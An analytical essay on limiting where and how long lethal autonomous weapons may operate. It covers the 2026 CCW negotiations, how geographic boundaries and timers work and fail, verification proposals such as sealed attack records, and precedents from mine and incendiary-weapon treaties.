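The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Removing the reference to predictability matters for limits on place and time because a user who can't predict how a weapon will behave can't judge whether an area is small or empty enough for its use.

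It is less certain how much of 7B's wording survived. In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week and said that it specified how people exercise control and included "relevant measures", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript. Italy also said that the report contained concrete measures, but neither speaker mentioned area or duration. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Some form of the limits probably survived, since the draft circulated the day before adoption apparently still included them, but they may be weaker than they were in December.

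Even the report's firmest language has limited force. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said for the record before the group adopted the report that it understood "must" to reflect only each state's existing obligations. Türkiye also said the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudging" the nature of any future instrument.

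### Existing law or new rules?

Almost every government that spoke on the subject agreed that a commander must sometimes restrict where an autonomous weapon operates and for how long. They mainly disagreed about who should decide when a restriction is necessary.

The United States holds that existing law already settles the question of limits on place and time. At the final session it listed three measures that the law on attacks always requires: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Restricting the area or duration is one way to limit that harm. In the US view, a compulsory list would sometimes require a step that protects nobody. For example, an hourly time limit on the Phalanx gun would achieve little. Australia similarly regards control as a means of complying with IHL, not as a separate obligation.

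Singapore objected to an Irish proposal that people should be able to act on their judgements throughout a weapon's operation, saying that in air defence nobody could intervene in time. The objection doesn't apply to limits on area and duration, because a commander sets those before an engagement. Such limits are more important when nobody can intervene in time during the engagement itself.

Russia goes further than the United States. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Under that approach, a navy could adopt strict geographical limits, but no other government could hold it to them.

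Supporters of a treaty answer that this discretion is the problem. Austria warned that without legal clarity there would be many national interpretations. Sri Lanka argued that militaries could cite the "operational context" to lower the required level of control whenever a conflict became difficult. The ICRC told the group that the listed measures reflect how forces already use autonomous weapons. If that is right, making them compulsory would mostly constrain careless militaries, since careful ones would have to change little. The American reply about useless measures is a reasonable objection to fixed numbers, but a much weaker one to a general duty to set some limit and leave the figure to the commander.

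Support for negotiating a treaty has grown. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* records that 42 states declared the draft ready for negotiations in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Those 70 are a majority, but a single objection can stop a decision in the CCW. States that favour negotiating also don't necessarily support any particular limit on place.

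### Why campaigners want bans as well

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, accepts limits on area and duration as part of human control. Its 2019 paper *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* lists restrictions on when and where a weapon operates among the components of meaningful control. In a statement on 4 March 2026, the coalition urged states to keep everything in the rolling text that related to such control (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The text then still contained both 7B and 7E.

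Human Rights Watch, which helped found the coalition, takes a similar position. In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked states to retain the restrictions on scale, targets, time, space and engagements. Docherty also wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, but said this could wait for negotiations. Neither organisation therefore opposes context limits, but both reject the idea that such limits could replace a ban.

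Some argue for allowing autonomous weapons where they could be used lawfully, such as in deserts and at sea. Human Rights Watch responded in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) and *Making the Case* (2016), both written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It argues that even if some of these uses would be lawful, once armies own the weapons, even armies that normally respect the law will be tempted to use them elsewhere when a battle goes badly. Repressive governments and armed groups could also acquire them and ignore the limits. Human Rights Watch therefore considers an outright ban safer, because it keeps the weapons out of arsenals.

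Another objection, made by Human Rights Watch in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), is that autonomous weapons would also threaten rights outside war, including in law enforcement. Police generally work where civilians live, and human rights law allows them to use lethal force only as a last resort. A rule that limits autonomous weapons on the battlefield would not apply if a government used the same weapons on a protest. The ICRC's August paper makes the same point about weapons that target people, and adds that armed groups and criminals might obtain them.

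Defenders of context limits can fairly reply that the danger depends heavily on what a weapon can target. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a destroyer is of no use to police, and it would not attack people on shore even if a commander moved it closer to a city. A drone that recognises human bodies would be dangerous anywhere. The arguments about misuse and policing therefore support a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, a ban the ICRC already wants. They give much weaker support to banning weapons that can attack only warships or submarines.

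Defenders can point out that a ban also depends on restraint. A government willing to fire outside a permitted area may be just as willing to build a banned weapon. Human Rights Watch is right that misuse is easier when a government already has the weapon, but many navies already own autonomous weapons and show no sign of giving them up. For those weapons, the realistic alternative to a limit on place and time may be no new rule.

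### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last days in detail from a treaty supporter's point of view. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states also supported finishing within a year.

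By Thursday evening, objections had left all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that is not agreed. A Friday draft called for a "framework protocol". Overnight, supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They first accepted an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but was presumed to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption.

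At about two in the morning, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the wording had changed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference agreed to this without settling whether the instrument would be binding.

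The deleted phrase described the two tiers, and limits on area and duration would have come under "restrictions". The phrase closely follows the CCW's full title, which refers to "prohibitions or restrictions" on the use of certain weapons, so Russia was objecting to a description of the convention's purpose. Removing it doesn't rule out such limits, but any member can now block them without contradicting the mandate.

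The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Before the conference, the United States and India had both proposed that states use future meetings to exchange information about their national practice. States could easily include limits on place and time, since militaries already use them, but describing a limit to other governments does not oblige a state to keep it.

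## Can limits on area and time be checked and enforced?

A weapon can usually stay within a set area and time limit, though less reliably in war than in a test. Its commanders can enforce these limits if they want to. Other governments have almost no way to confirm in advance that the weapon will comply, and the best-known proposal for confirming afterwards that it did dates from 2013 and has not been implemented.

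### How boundaries and timers work, and how they fail

A geographic limit is normally a set of coordinates that the user loads before launch. The weapon repeatedly estimates its position, usually from satellite signals, and compares the estimate with the boundary. If the weapon is outside the boundary or about to cross it, the software blocks firing and turns the weapon back, lands it or destroys it. The check has to cover the target's position as well as the weapon's. A mine such as CAPTOR could stay where the navy moored it while its torpedo sinks a submarine seven kilometres outside the permitted area.

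Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so an enemy can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost its position. Spoofing makes a boundary harder to enforce than jamming does, because the weapon may be over a town while its computer calculates that it is over water.

Both are common near conflicts. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted about 970 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf. Two days before the tanker Front Eagle collided with another tanker, its transponder placed it on land in Iran. The United Arab Emirates blamed the collision on a navigational misjudgement, so interference may not have caused it, but the reported position was plainly false. In August 2025 an attack drone crashed in a field in southern Estonia.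 Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone, aimed at Russia, that Russian interference had pushed off course. If they were right, the drone crossed an international border that its users had every reason to respect.

Inertial navigation, which tracks a weapon's own acceleration and rotation, is immune to jamming, but its error grows with time, typically by about a nautical mile per hour in a good aircraft system. Matching camera images to a map can correct the drift over land but not over open water, which has no landmarks. Satellite signals don't reach underwater craft, so they have to surface or take bearings from the seabed. If a craft can do neither, an unmeasured current of half a knot will carry it about 22 km in a day, which is more than the 20 km radius of the circle in the first section's worked example. A careful user would set the programmed boundary inside the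 authorised one by at least the largest likely error, but after a day that margin would leave no usable area. An area limit underwater therefore needs either a short time limit or regular position fixes.

Time limits are more reliable than area limits because a clock needs no outside signal. When the time is up, a self-destruct mechanism blows the weapon up, while a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation disables the weapon when an essential component, usually the battery, runs out. It is a good backup because it works even if the software fails. All of these mechanisms can fail. The 1996 rules on landmines allow up to 10% of self-destructing anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and up to one in 1,000 to remain active after 120 days.

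Designers must decide what a weapon does when it loses its communication link. Shutting down is safer, but it lets an enemy disable the weapon with a jammer. If the weapon carries on, it will keep attacking on the basis of old information.

Even perfectly enforced limits on area and time would not protect a ferry that enters the area after the weapon is activated. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on drone computing, describes runtime verification, in which software monitors a system during operation for breaches of its safety rules. This software could detect when the time limit has expired. To protect the ferry, it would have to recognise civilians, which the area limit was meant to make unnecessary.

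### What commanders can ensure

On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar, a US air controller changed the battery in a satellite-navigation receiver that held a target's coordinates. The receiver restarted showing its own position, which the controller passed to a bomber. The bomb flew accurately to those coordinates and killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies. An autonomous weapon would likewise stay within a boundary that had been entered wrongly, so someone other than the person who enters the boundary needs to check it.

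Limits on area and time are easier to enforce than a rule such as "attack only warships", which relies on the target-recognition software being right. The ICRC (2026) warns that some kinds of AI make autonomous weapons much less predictable, because the same input may not always produce the same output. Separate code can enforce a boundary or timer through a simple lock on the firing circuit, which doesn't depend on how the recognition software behaves.

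National legal reviews provide another check. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says they must repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon works or what effects it has. A reviewer could therefore approve a weapon for the open sea and require a fresh review before anyone used it in a harbour. The ICRC also holds that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The law may require a commander to use a weapon that a person can stop if one is available and would spare civilians.

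Enforcement depends on the armed force wanting to keep the limit. The officer who sets the boundary is often the one who would gain from moving it, and entering new coordinates takes much less time than a legal review.

### Why a boundary is harder to inspect than a missile

Arms control inspectors have usually counted or measured things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and say that no comparable measurement exists for AI.

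Software causes much of the difficulty. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one, and that a government that let inspectors read its code could install a different version after they left.

Context limits are also hard to verify because they govern where and when a weapon is used, not the weapon itself. The treaty banned the SS-20 everywhere, but an autonomous anti-ship missile could be lawful in mid-ocean and banned outside a busy port. An inspector with complete access could confirm that the missile was able to obey a boundary, but could not know where a commander would set one next month.

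A limit on place is in one respect easier to check than a ban on autonomy. Outsiders can often establish where a strike in a town happened, because it leaves wreckage, witnesses and usually video, but they can rarely establish whether the weapon or a person chose the target. A government accused of breaking a ban on autonomy can say that an operator chose it. It is equally hard to establish how long the weapon had been active, and underwater even the location of a strike may be uncertain.

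### Sealed records and later inquiry

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to establish who chose the target of an attack. They designed it to check compliance with a ban under which a person would have to order every attack by a remotely operated weapon. Altmann updated the scheme in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

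1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. Tamper-resistant "glass boxes", whose design is open to all parties, store the hashes with the times. The station also sends its code to the weapon immediately after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact.
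4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure channel. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, when the information no longer has military value, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because somebody has raised doubts. It computes the hashes again and compares them.

Matching hashes prove that the state has not altered the record since sealing it, but the record could have been false from the start. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks, but accepts that researchers still need to build and test the scheme and study how states might cheat.

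To check limits on area and time, the sealed record would instead have to contain the boundary and time limit loaded into the weapon, the moment of activation, and the weapon's track. If a freighter sank just outside a declared zone, an inquiry could then learn whether the navy had drawn the boundary in the wrong place or the weapon had strayed. But if an enemy had fed the weapon's receiver false position signals, the record would show the weapon inside the zone. The record also has to survive. Altmann suggests that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack should first transmit their data to the control station, but an underwater weapon may have no communication link.

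Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such proof, together with inspections and national intelligence, would deter cheating. That seems plausible for a large programme in peacetime, but less so for a government that is losing a war and expects any inquiry to come a year later.

### Other ways to check

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed the history of arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and concluded that success depends on whether governments want restraint and whether it is feasible. Governments want it when a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value. It is feasible when there is a clear line, states can stay behind it in practice, and they can see whether others are doing so. It also helps if only a few states need to agree. Context limits do poorly on most of these counts. "Not in cities" is a fairly clear line, but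 "not where civilians are present" depends on facts that change by the hour. Dozens of states can build armed drones, so many would need to agree.

They also considered having a treaty regulate physical characteristics, such as size, payload and endurance, instead of software. This suits limits on area and time unusually well, because a weapon with fuel for five minutes can't search for two hours, whatever its code permits. Inspectors could also check a fuel tank or a battery much more easily than a program. But the rule would not stop someone from launching the weapon beside a town. Another option is to regulate behaviour that others can see, such as how close an uncrewed naval vessel may come to other ships.

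Newer proposals would build the limit into hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests secure chips that could prove how a military drone is configured or stop it from running outside agreed rules. It calls the military use speculative and raises the problem of how to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins. It also describes a region lock for chips in general, which would disable a chip unless it shows it is close enough to an approved server. This would not rely on satellite positioning, but a weapon would need a working link to the server.

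*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes cryptographically sealing and registering a mission plan once officers approve it, then using hardware to enforce it. A system could lose its registration if its learning were updated without authorisation, which addresses the problem of software changing after inspection. But the worked example is an unarmed rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and the paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later one.

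| Proposal | What other states could learn | What they could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Whether a state has altered a record since the attack | Whether the weapon's position data were true |
| Software inspection | What code the weapon held that day | What code someone installed later |
| Limits on endurance and payload | How far and how long a weapon could operate | Where its users would send it |
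| Rules on visible behaviour | Where a surface vessel sails and how it reacts to others | What a submerged weapon does, or who chose a target |
| Secure chips | Which rules the chip contains | Whether the chip still controls the weapon |
| Registered mission plans, if shared | Which limits an officer approved, and when | Whether civilians were in the approved area |

### Do limits on place leak?

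Campaigners object that once armies own a weapon, they will use it in forbidden places. The best historical test of this is the Phalanx, a gun designed for ships on the open sea. In 2005 American forces began using a land version in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at their bases, including in Baghdad, one of the most crowded places in the country. They changed the ammunition so that rounds that missed would explode in the air instead of falling on the city.

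The case shows that the habit of keeping a weapon at sea offers little protection by itself. It doesn't show that states would break a treaty rule, because no treaty forbade the move. The limit on targets held better than the limit on place, since the gun still fired at incoming projectiles and not at people or vehicles. A strict rule on place would have denied a defence to people under mortar fire.

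A weapon can also become autonomous without being moved. The ICRC warned in 2021 that many remote-controlled systems could already identify and track targets, and that a software upgrade "or even just a change of doctrine" would let them attack by themselves. Its example was sentry guns on some borders, which selected human targets automatically but, as far as the ICRC knew, still needed a person's authorisation to fire.

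This change seems most likely to have happened in Ukraine. There is good evidence that both sides use drones that home in on a target after jamming cuts the operator's link, but a person has usually picked that target, so these are not autonomous weapons. The evidence for weapons that pick their own targets is weaker. In October 2023 the developer of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out autonomous strikes on a small scale, but a developer has an interest in saying so. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. That assessment drew on captured hardware, but it came from an enemy and described a capability, not a particular strike. Altmann says only that early models "may have been used" in Ukraine in 2023.

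Even the well-documented part of this record is a reason not to rely on geographic limits alone. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to make drones less dependent on operators, and it also disrupts the satellite signals that a weapon uses to stay inside its boundary. Much of the fighting is in or near towns, so armies have the most reason to remove human control in the places where a geographic limit is most important and hardest to keep.

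### Mines and incendiary weapons

Governments have tried to limit weapons by place and time before. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and moored ones to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. It also banned laying mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping. Although a navy could evade this ban by claiming any other purpose, France and Germany still refused to accept it.

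Even at sea, supposedly the easy case, limits on where mines may be laid have been weak. In the First World War both sides mined trade routes heavily, and in 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway. The duty to warn shipping has lasted better than those limits. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law by failing to give notice of mines in Nicaraguan ports. The rule that mines must become harmless if they break loose has been a useful design standard, but it still fails at times, as when live mines drifted across the Black Sea in 2022.

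Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the CCW, came closer to the limits now under discussion. An army could lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines only in marked areas that it monitored and fenced to keep civilians out. Anti-personnel mines laid elsewhere had to destroy or deactivate themselves. India and Pakistan, both bound by the protocol, mined their border during the crisis of 2001–02. Both said they had followed its rules, but Landmine Monitor, a campaigners' research project, recorded civilian casualties on both sides. By then most states had given up on restrictions and joined the 1997 ban.

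The ban on mines triggered by people greatly reduced the number of victims, according to the ICRC, which is strong evidence for banning weapons that target people. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Mines triggered by vehicles remain legal under restrictions. This combination of a ban and limits is much closer to what the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons than to a rule for whole domains.

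Protocol III of the CCW, agreed in 1980, is the closest precedent for a rule that keeps a lawful weapon out of towns. It forbids attacks with air-dropped incendiary weapons on military targets within a concentration of civilians. It allows attacks with ground-launched ones if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. The protocol covers only munitions "primarily designed" to burn, which leaves out most white phosphorus shells because armies classify them as smoke or illumination rounds. The United States joined with a reservation allowing it to use incendiaries in populated areas if it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives.

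The joint Russian-Syrian military campaign used incendiary weapons in Aleppo and Idlib provinces in 2016. Russia is bound by the protocol restricting these weapons, but Syria was not at the time. Human Rights Watch documented at least 18 such attacks in nine weeks, some of them on populated areas. It could identify the weapons because they burn visibly and leave recognisable remains. An autonomous strike on a town would leave no comparable evidence that the weapon had selected its own target.

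Scharre and Lamberth also find more generally that complete bans, such as those on blinding lasers and poison gas, have mostly held, while rules that allowed bombers and submarines in some circumstances but not others collapsed in wartime. In 1940 Hitler held back from bombing British cities until German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated. An autonomous weapon that strayed over a boundary could cause a limit to collapse in the same way.

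The comparison is somewhat unfair to limits on place, because the weapons that states banned outright were mostly less useful than bombers and submarines. Some rules about place have also lasted, including the treaties that keep certain weapons off the seabed and out of space. Scharre and Lamberth explain that those rules drew a clear line around places where the weapons had little military value. Autonomous weapons, however, would be very valuable in a city under siege.

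### Rules that bind without inspectors

Defenders of context limits can reply that most of the law of war has no inspectors. Nobody verifies in advance that an army will spare hospitals. Instead, soldiers learn the rule in training, lawyers review weapons and plans, commanders fear retaliation, and courts sometimes punish violators. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, and on blinding lasers, although none of these bans has compliance measures. Inspection powers may also go unused. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

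This is a good reason to think a rule can be worth having even if others can't verify it, but it gives less assurance that the rule would work well. States gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification, was notoriously violated. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reciprocity restrains governments in wartime more than legal duty does. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind. By that reasoning, two states with vulnerable cities might keep autonomous weapons away from each other's towns, but a state fighting an opponent that could not retaliate would have much less reason to.

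Prosecution has the same weakness. At Nuremberg the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules protecting merchant ships from submarines, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways. A court judging an autonomous strike would also need to know what boundary the commander had set, when the weapon became active and what the commander knew about civilians in the area. Sealed records would help most in establishing these facts, and a state could start keeping them for its own courts without waiting for a treaty.
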